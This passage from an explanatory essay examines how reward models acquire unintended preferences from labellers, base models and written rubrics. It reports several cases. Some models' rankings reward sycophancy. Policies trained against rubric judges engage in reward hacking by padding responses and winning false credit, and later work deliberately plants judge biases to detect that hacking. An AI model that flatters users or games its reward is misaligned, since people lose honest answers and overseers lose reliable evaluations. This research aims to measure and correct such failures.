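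Much of this agreement was appropriate, which is a better reason to doubt the simple explanation. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differ in the most worrying cases, where users were wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters favoured validation even more strongly when the user was wrong about these topics, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly preferred responses that challenged the user.

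As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

These gaps are raw comparisons, so the more agreeable responses may also have been longer, warmer or better in other ways. The researchers also didn't train a model on any of these labels. Still, the gaps raise the possibility that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general, even if every label were sensible. If most users in a dataset are right, labellers will usually be right to choose the response that agrees. Preventing this would take enough pairs in which the user is wrong and the labeller chose the correction.

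### Who labels, and how carefully?

The datasets differ in who labelled the responses and what they were asked to do. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who type in their own requests and pick the answer they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment recruited labellers in five countries to capture a range of values. The prompts, responses and instructions also differ, so the labellers alone may not explain the differences between the datasets.

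Comparisons within a dataset give better evidence. Movva and colleagues estimated how strongly each labeller in the Community Alignment dataset reacted to each feature. Labellers disagreed most about layout. Overall they strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The strength of layout preferences varied with age, gender and education, while reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics. A reward model that gives each response one score, regardless of who reads it, has to apply the majority's preference for lists to the 18% as well.

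The researchers also tried adjusting the weight on layout for each labeller. Using 16 of a labeller's conversations to make this adjustment improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. They chose layout partly because tailoring it to individuals is fairly harmless, whereas tailoring political content could trap people in echo chambers.

MultiPref, another dataset in *Feedback Forensics*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the labeller, because experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. The difference for structured formatting was smaller, with strengths of 0.22 and 0.23 for experts and 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts. So expertise weakened the preference for long, formatted answers, but most of it remained. Findeis and colleagues suggest that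 non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Non-experts may also have been less able to check the content, or may have liked more explanation.

Haste could have a similar effect, although none of these studies varied how much time labellers had. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all labels come from careful labellers, who ignore layout and choose the better of two responses 80% of the time. The other half come from hurried labellers, who ignore quality and choose the tidier response 70% of the time.

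When the better response is also tidier, it wins $(80 + 70)/2 = 75\%$ of comparisons. When the worse response is tidier, the better one wins only $(80 + 30)/2 = 55\%$. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.20, so the best-fitting scores give 0.65 for quality and 0.45 for tidiness. With careful labellers alone, they would give 1.39 for quality and nothing for tidiness. Including the hasty labellers therefore creates a reward for tidiness and cuts the reward for quality by more than half, which makes it much easier for a tidy but worse response to win.

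Hurried labellers would do less damage if they chose at random instead of all making the same mistake. The better response would then win 65% of the time whatever the layout, which would lower the reward for quality to 0.62 but leave the reward for tidiness at zero.

### Mixing datasets with opposite preferences

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, though they didn't train a model on a mixture to test this.

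Their figures allow a rough estimate for refusals. Refusals win about 34.5% of the time in Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, responses that go along with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points, so refusals of those requests win about 57% of the time. If a developer combined equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, the Arena votes would count for more, because the feature was active in 16% of the Arena pairs and only 9% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The combined win rate would be about 42.6%, and a reward model that treated all these pairs alike would learn a penalty of about 0.3 for refusing. That is less than half the penalty it would learn from Chatbot Arena alone, but the model would still penalize refusals, even though the developer may have added HH-RLHF to make it safer.

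This assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the datasets, but it often can from their prompts. Reddit posts asking for advice don't look much like PRISM's conversations about religion, so the reward model could learn to reward slang in answers to one and penalise it in answers to the other. The developer may want that, since a joke can suit a casual question but not a serious one. But the learned preference may depend on an incidental property of the prompts, such as their length or topic, instead of how serious they are. The policy could then answer a grieving user with a joke because they wrote in the casual style of a Reddit post.

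## How much does the starting language model decide?

When the labels give no information about a feature, its effect on the score depends on what the network learned before training on preference pairs.

### What a reward model starts with

When a developer turns Llama 3.1 8B into a reward model, the only new part is a row of 4,096 weights at the end. The other 7.5 billion or so come from the language model, whose hidden states already carry information about such things as topic, tone and layout. Training adjusts the network in small steps. Since many scoring rules fit the same comparisons about equally well, those steps will probably lead to a rule close to the starting point.

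Suppose the starting network clearly distinguishes polite replies from rude ones but barely detects arithmetic errors. If the better responses in the training pairs are usually both polite and correct, the reward model can lower its loss quickly by relying on politeness. Learning to detect arithmetic errors would then reduce the loss less. A starting network that was good at detecting arithmetic errors could learn a different rule from the same pairs.

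Researchers have documented the effect of the starting model most thoroughly for accuracy. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data for *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). Llama 3 models were the usual choice at the time, but the best alternatives of similar size scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench. Instruction tuning mattered too. A reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B got 64.7% of the safety comparisons right, while one built from Meta's instruction-tuned version got 84.6%. On ordinary chat they scored almost the same, at 93.9% and 95.3%.

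Some of the results from Malik and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effect of the starting model and the effect of the training pairs. These are scores on two subsets of RewardBench 2:

| Starting model | Training pairs | Math | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 60.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 71.6 | 83.4 |

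Each row is the best of several training runs, so small differences mean little. With the Skywork pairs, starting from Qwen instead of Tulu adds 11 points in mathematics, which Qwen models are known to be good at. The pairs matter more on the Focus subset, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question. Switching to the Skywork pairs adds 22 points there for the Tulu model. So how much the starting model matters depends on the ability or preference in question.

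### Same data, different pretraining seeds

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show what a reward model favours among acceptable answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined this more directly. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and which sample of the pretraining text it read. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size.

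The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs like those in training. At the largest size, their accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when selecting the best of 16 responses from a policy, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

Reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to share errors. When one of them picked a response, others with the same seed scored it higher than reward models with different seeds did. Disagreements between reward models grew when the researchers used one of them to train a summarisation policy, because training moved the policy's outputs away from pairs like those the reward models were trained on.

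This shows that preference data can leave many of a reward model's preferences undetermined, even when every starting network has the same design and was trained on the same text. But the differences came from chance, and a developer could not have used the experiment to predict which responses the reward model from a particular seed would favour. Researchers later looked for differences that a developer could predict from the choice of model family.

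### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a method called exhaustive token search. They gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the response. The vocabularies, which included word fragments, computer code and emojis, had about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. The method is guaranteed to find only the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses.

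One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten reward models, the choice of starting model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked tokens.

Other influences may therefore matter a lot too. For example, Christian and colleagues found that the reward models gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, and suspected that this was a side effect of training for harmlessness.

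The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" came from only one prompt. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They again used ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the prompt. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording such as "in the world" instead of "ever".

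To avoid picking words by hand, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship". For each reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the words in each kind.

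When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The difference was consistent, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Their averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If two groups follow bell curves that far apart, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

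The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models also reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The Gemma-based models then ranked agency words higher than the Llama-based models did. A reward model that favoured the word "love" itself, perhaps because it is common, would score it highly as an answer to either question. The reversal therefore suggests that the scores depended on what the words mean as answers.

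A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave a less clear result. As answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so here the reward models may partly have been responding to the words themselves.

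Llama-based reward models favor agency words only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

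The researchers also compared the two language models across their whole shared vocabulary. They calculated the implicit reward, as in DPO, that would turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that the ratio of probabilities behind it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

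Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. Suppose Gemma gives a token a 1% chance and Llama gives it 30%. The score is $0.155 \times 3.4$, or about 0.53. If the chances were one in a trillion and one in a billion, the ratio would be larger, but the score would be practically zero.

On the original prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, so it was the word that most distinguished Llama's answers from Gemma's. "Love" had the second-lowest, −0.39. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size.

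Christian and colleagues do not settle why a language model that is likely to write a word would become a reward model that scores it highly. The reason is not obvious, because the row of weights that produces the score is new. One possibility is that the hidden state carries information about how natural an answer seems, and training adjusts the new row to use it because labellers usually choose natural answers.

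### How much preference data removes it

The ten public reward models differ in more than their starting model. For instance, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. One pair used about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback.

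In the Skywork runs, researchers saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first check and narrowed early in training. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap did not close.

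More data helped, and its source made little difference. The researchers estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama. That figure probably depends on their use of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and may keep a reward model closer to its starting point. A larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the runs don't separate the effect of new comparisons from that of longer training.

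The estimate didn't hold for a third starting model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The reward models trained from it favoured communion even more strongly than those trained from Gemma. Their gap with the Llama-based models didn't narrow during the Skywork run, and it remained with 106,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The developers had added a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text. It may well have preserved the starting model's preferences too, so this case is weak evidence of what the same amount of data would do without a regulariser. The original "Love" and "Freedom" reward models belong to this regularised family, so they are a rather favourable example for the inheritance theory.

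In the researchers' own Skywork runs, that contrast didn't reappear at the very top of the rankings. By the end, the five highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based model were variants of "wonder" and "sonder" and the word "Possibility". For the Llama-based model, they were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The inherited difference was in the typical rank of many words, so a reader who looked only at the highest-scoring tokens could easily miss it.

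Unlike the experiment on pretraining seeds, this work finds a difference whose direction one can predict from the starting model, and it tracks that difference through training. But it is less controlled, because Gemma and Llama differ in their pretraining text, design, vocabulary and instruction tuning, and the comparison can't show which of these is responsible. All of the controlled runs also began with instruction-tuned models, so the evidence that the difference goes back to pretraining comes from the pretrained models' own probabilities, which show it too.

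### Is there an inherited preference for style?

People don't use chat assistants mainly for one-word answers, and labellers rarely compare them. The scores for single tokens are therefore mostly extrapolation, and are sometimes badly wrong. After training, the Qwen-based reward model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer responses. But those responses came from an automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens, so they weren't typical answers either.

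The bigger problem for a question about style is that a preference between "Freedom" and "Love" concerns what a response says, not how it says it. In their conclusion, Christian and colleagues suggest that preference training deals effectively with style and tone but fails to override inherited values. They didn't test the claim about style, but there is good reason to expect some difference. Preference datasets contain many pairs that differ in length or layout, so labels can correct whatever the starting model favoured. Far fewer pairs contrast freedom with love. By the same reasoning, inherited preferences about style are most likely to survive for features that rarely differ within a pair, such as a particular rhythm or turn of phrase.

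Several findings suggest, but don't establish, that reward models inherit style from the language models they start from. When Christian and colleagues compared the two small language models, the pair of asterisks that starts bold text scored even lower than "Love". The biggest difference between Gemma's answers and Llama's was therefore in formatting. But the asterisks had almost no effect in the comparisons with larger Gemma models, and the researchers didn't check whether reward models inherited this difference.

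Lists provide a more suggestive case. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses contained lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. The researchers trained policies with five reward models that had different pretraining seeds, and for three of the five, the share of outputs with lists rose to roughly half. The seeds may explain why this happened with only three of the reward models, but so could chance in training the policies. Lists may also have been linked to something labellers liked.

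It is harder to tell whether the starting model affects a reward model's preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured long correct answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them. The older model also had different training data, so its starting model may have had nothing to do with the difference.

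Malik and colleagues tested reward models on full-length answers, which is closer to normal use. They found a slight lean towards responses from the language model each reward model started from, even among reward models trained on the same pairs. But responses from different language models differ in content and quality as well as style, and the researchers didn't separate these effects.

There is also some evidence about tone, though it comes from policies rather than reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues used a model of polite speech to estimate how language models weigh competing goals in what they say. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of starting model had an effect that was largest at the beginning of training and then shrank but did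 not disappear.

To show that a reward model had inherited a preference for style apart from content, researchers would need full-length responses with the same content in two styles, such as with and without a closing offer of more help. They could train reward models from several language models, with several seeds for each, on the same pairs of responses, where either both responses in a pair include the offer or neither does. If the preference is inherited, the increase in score from adding the offer should vary more between starting models than between seeds. It should also be larger for starting models that are more likely to write such offers. The researchers could then add training pairs that differ only in the offer and count how many it takes for the reward models to agree about it.

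Even then, some other difference between the model families might be responsible. A stricter test would take two copies of one language model and train one further on texts that end with the offer, and the other on the same texts without it. Both copies would then get the same reward-model training. If only the reward model trained from the first copy gave the offer a bonus, the researchers could attribute that bonus to the starting model. This test would also work for a preference that every current family shares, which comparing Gemma with Llama could not reveal.

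## What changes when the criteria are written down?

A developer who dislikes unnecessary offers of more help at the end of responses could collect preference pairs that teach a reward model to penalise them. It would be quicker to write "Don't offer more help unless the user seems to need it." But that sentence can affect training only once it is turned into numbers, which developers can do in several ways.

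### From a sentence to a reward

The oldest way to use written criteria is to replace the human labeller with an AI one. The developer gives a language model a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and the model picks the response that fits the principle better. A scorer then learns from these choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then turned the results into 75 principles that a model can apply in this way, such as "Choose the response that is the least dangerous or hateful."

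Style can affect the scores through both the labels and the scorer's training. If two responses are equally harmless, the labeller still has to choose one, and it may choose the tidier. The scorer can also learn to favour features that appear in the better responses but don't make them better, as it can with human labels.

With an AI judge, the verdict becomes the reward, so there is no separate scorer to train. The developer can read the judge's written assessment, but the assessment doesn't prove what produced the verdict. For example, a judge may favor an answer for its confident tone but write that the answer was accurate.

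*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives this formula for combining a judge's verdicts on the criteria of a rubric:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_k$ is positive for things the developer wants and negative for things they don't.

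Suppose a rubric for the bread question gives 5 points for explaining that yeast produces carbon dioxide, 3 for explaining how the dough holds the gas, and 2 for not adding an unneeded offer of help. A response that explains both but ends with an offer gets $8/10 = 0.8$. Without the offer, it gets 1.0. A response that has no offer but doesn't explain how the dough holds the gas gets 0.7. Anyone can see from the rubric how much the offer lowers the score, which nobody could see from the parameters of a standard reward model.

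A style that no criterion mentions doesn't raise the score directly, but it can still affect the judge's decisions. A heading such as "How the dough holds the gas" might lead the judge to give credit for a vague paragraph underneath it. If most criteria ask for some piece of content, a longer response can also score higher, because it has more chances to satisfy them and little risk of losing points.

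A program that compares the final answer with a known solution doesn't check tone. Developers often require a fixed format so that the program can find the answer, but the rest of the wording isn't directly rewarded or penalized. Programs can also check style, but only for patterns that someone has anticipated. A search for "Let me know if" would miss another offer of help, such as "Happy to go deeper on any of this."

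### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from simple principles for choosing between responses and towards explaining why the model should act in certain ways.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is clearest about flattery. It says Claude should not be obsequious or sycophantic, and it distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". It also discourages hedging everything. Its definition of genuine helpfulness includes no rule about length or layout. The model is supposed to work out what the user wants, including standards the user wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.

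OpenAI's Model Spec has more to do with style. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, lists the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI describes the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and says the formatting guidance aims for clarity and usability in bullet points, code or speech. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that include expressing uncertainty, avoiding formatting errors and not being sycophantic. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying it hopes its models will behave like "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. OpenAI has since revised the document.

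These documents settle some arguments about whether a reward model's preference is a bias. A modest reward for warmth matches what OpenAI asked for, while a reward for praising a bad poem contradicts both companies' documents. But most of the guidance on style depends on the situation. "Thorough but efficient" could justify a response of 200 words or 600, and the labeller or judge has to decide which.

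### A reward for sycophancy

Anthropic's older principles could serve directly as questions for an AI labeller. The new constitution is a long discussion of reasons and priorities, so anyone who wants a rubric has to translate it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, which produced 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. (They suggest that the same procedure would work for other specifications, such as the Model Spec, and cite a version of it dated 18 August 2026.)

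The researchers wanted each criterion to cover one behaviour, so that they could change its weight without changing anything else. They therefore made excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback two separate criteria rather than opposite ends of one scale. Their experiments used 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the responses differed often enough for the criterion to be informative.

They took the initial weights from AI feedback. They gave a language model the full constitution and several responses to a prompt, and asked which response best accorded with it. Then they removed the winner and asked again, until they had a complete ranking. The same model also scored every response on the 89 criteria. If $\phi_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, the reward is a weighted sum:

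$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \beta_k\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

The researchers chose the weights $\beta_k$ that made the rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model. This extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that, at each step, the chance of a response being picked is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

where the sum covers the responses still available. With two responses left, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

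Sycophancy had to be graded differently because a response alone doesn't show whether its praise is warranted. The grader could request a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and check whether the model's judgement changed.

The researchers repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. When responses had equal scores on everything else, Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic one higher, even though the constitution in its prompt discourages sycophancy.

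All three models had the same text, so the text alone didn't determine the preference. The most likely explanation is that Gemma's own preferences influenced the ranking. But each model also graded the responses and wrote most of them, so grading errors or differences between the responses may have contributed. The sycophancy rankings used in the fit also covered only 100 poems and mathematical solutions, each with an approving and a disapproving user.

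The unwanted reward was easy to find because it was one number with the wrong sign. Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy. They also penalised "performative independence", meaning a judgement that shifts away from the user's opinion, so that contradicting the user wouldn't become a way to score well. Then they fine-tuned each language model on the responses that the corrected reward ranked highest.

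To test the result, they asked the models to rate the same piece of writing twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. Larger penalties narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on written arguments, which the researchers had kept out of training. Some difference remained even with the largest penalty, partly because the grader sometimes underrated how sycophantic a response was.

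As a more general safeguard, the researchers also refitted the weights so that a desirable behaviour could never have a negative weight and an undesirable one could never have a positive weight. They left the criteria for liberal and conservative arguments unconstrained. For the constrained criteria, the rankings still determined how much each behaviour mattered, but not whether it counted as good or bad. The main results were similar with this version.

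A constraint of this kind is weaker than a penalty. If the rankings favour sycophancy, the constrained weight will normally end up at zero, which removes the reward for flattery without penalising it. Some flattery could still earn reward through a related criterion, such as warmth.

Another experiment tested preferences that the criteria could not capture. The researchers altered labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Standard reward models learned the bias, and so did the policies trained with them. The rubric-based reward changed little, with or without the constraint. One of its criteria measured whether a person's gender affected the recommendation, but none measured which gender benefited.

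The same should hold for style. If labellers like closing offers of help and no criterion covers them, the rubric can reflect that preference only through criteria that happen to correlate with it. That is an advantage if the preference is a bias, but the rubric will also mostly miss any good quality that labellers have noticed and nobody thought to write down.

### Letting people edit the description

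Gaebler and colleagues could correct the sign because they knew what the people who wrote the constitution wanted. When a model learns an individual's preferences, that person seems the obvious one to correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with about 900 people. Half chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and half chose between films.

Their method first asks a language model why someone might choose each option in many sample pairs. It condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity" for films, and finds the direction for each in an embedding model's output. A person's preferences then become a short list of weights, $\theta$, instead of thousands of unnamed numbers.

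Participants made 20 choices. After each one, some of them saw what the model had inferred, for example that they liked emotional films, and could affirm or remove the inference. Others could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The final fit combined the choices with the edits:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

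Here $\bar\theta$ holds the preferences that the person confirmed or edited, and $\mu$ sets how strongly they count. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used in the fit.

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding edits: affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits: five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

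Describing preferences in words helped the model learn from very few choices, and letting participants affirm or remove inferences about their preferences usually helped a little more. For films, these edits didn't improve accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. So someone may endorse a description of their preferences that doesn't predict their choices any better.

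Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the rest may be differences in subject matter that nobody has a preference about, but the researchers didn't test the chatbot dimensions on people.

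### What a list leaves out

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, along with records of which ones people had upvoted, accepted, cited or given prizes. This gave them 42 prediction tasks. For each task they compared three predictors:

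- programs that check features of the text
- the programs together with written criteria that a language model applies
- a language model trained on the texts and the recorded choices, which can also see the scores on the criteria.

The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the written criteria and the trained model. Spangher and colleagues measure performance by how far a predictor's AUC exceeds 0.5, the score for guessing. On upvotes for Reddit stories, the written criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model about 0.79. The criteria therefore captured $0.165/0.29$, or 57%, of the trained model's improvement over guessing, and the gap is the other 43%.

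Averaged over a whole field, the criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although single tasks in mathematics and coding had gaps of up to 26% and 28%. Peer review and creative writing had the largest gaps. Who made the choice also mattered:

| What the predictors had to predict | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Stories that editors chose for best-of lists | no gap |
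| Upvotes on jokes | about 85% |
| Academic papers that won prizes | 64% |
| Academic papers that reviewers accepted | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Stories that the public rated | 57% |

The paper's introduction puts humour with peer review and creative writing, the fields where criteria capture 61% to 85%, but the paper also calls humour "highly articulable". These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because the 85% for jokes lies on the border between the two groups. That figure also comes from a single task, upvotes on one Reddit forum. Humour differs more clearly in how little programs can check, since they captured only 34% of what the written criteria did, the lowest share of any field. A judge can often recognise a good misdirection from a description of one, but nobody has managed to write a formula for one.

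#### Could the gap be spurious?

A trained model can beat a list of criteria by exploiting something irrelevant, such as traces of when someone posted a joke. Spangher and colleagues checked for such signals by scrambling the words to see whether a feature still predicted the outcome. They also checked whether a feature worked within a genre, since first-person stories might do well only because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and upvotes. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature measured the quality of the work or the circumstances of its selection. When they planted false signals, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, their tests detected all of them.

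They then compared texts with similar values of a spurious feature, deleted giveaways such as signatures, or subtracted the part of each prediction that the spurious features explained. For the Reddit stories, this lowered the trained model's AUC towards 0.73. Even at that level, the criteria's AUC of 0.665 would amount to about 72% of the signal, leaving a smaller gap.

More criteria would probably not close the gap. The researchers kept searching until new criteria stopped helping, and estimated that an unlimited search would raise the 0.665 only to 0.668. Better instructions and stronger judges also made only small differences. But language models or automated searches supplied all the criteria, so a rubric written by an experienced fiction editor might do better.

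Deciding what is spurious also takes judgement. Comparing only texts of similar length removes the advantage of length, even if readers liked a story partly because it was longer.

#### What the trained model notices

Two people read texts that the trained model rated highly but the written criteria didn't, and compared them with texts on which the two ratings were close. In the first group, they noticed clear writing, surprises, new ideas and no overused idioms. In a separate comparison of 7,236 machine-written stories, the written criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

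Much of what the list missed was therefore style, even though one of the strongest written criteria for stories was that they should read aloud without stumbling. That criterion covers rhythm, but putting it into words apparently didn't let the judge recognise everything readers responded to.

These differences affect which text a model picks. When the two models picked different papers from the same group, the more-cited paper was the trained model's pick 4.4 times as often as it was the other model's. The ratio was 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers to mathematics questions.

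Spangher and colleagues argue that emphasising written criteria loses unwritten preferences, but that the reverse isn't true. To test this, they had both models rank the same pools of responses, most of them written by language models. The response the trained model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile on the written criteria, but the response that ranked highest on the criteria was at only about the 60th percentile for the trained model.

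This is weaker evidence than the results on human texts. The trained model received the scores on the criteria as input, so some asymmetry was to be expected. No reader judged the generated responses, and the researchers didn't train a policy on either reward. The comparison makes it likely that choosing responses by a list of criteria loses something a trained scorer rewards, but not that readers would miss it.

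### Policies that learn the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more direct evidence of what happens when a policy trains against a rubric. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding whether each response met the criteria. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges.

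During training, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the response had only implied, or accepted statements that were only roughly on topic. In the bread example, a response that only mentions bubbles could earn the 3 points for explaining how the dough holds the gas.

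A stronger judge can't penalise something the rubric doesn't cover. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge, the evaluating judges preferred its responses to the original model's only when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's. Training had made the policy's responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

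Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and many rewarded the presence of some piece of content. The researchers found that such criteria were associated with longer responses containing more claims, and with lower ratings from the judges who didn't use the rubric. The evidence is correlational, but it fits how the rubric is scored, since adding content can earn points and no criterion deducts them. A policy can learn to write long responses even if no labeller likes them and no criterion mentions length.

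A policy can also exploit the judge's own preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge. Because they know the biases, they can tell when the policy starts to exploit them, which is hard to do when several unknown biases overlap.

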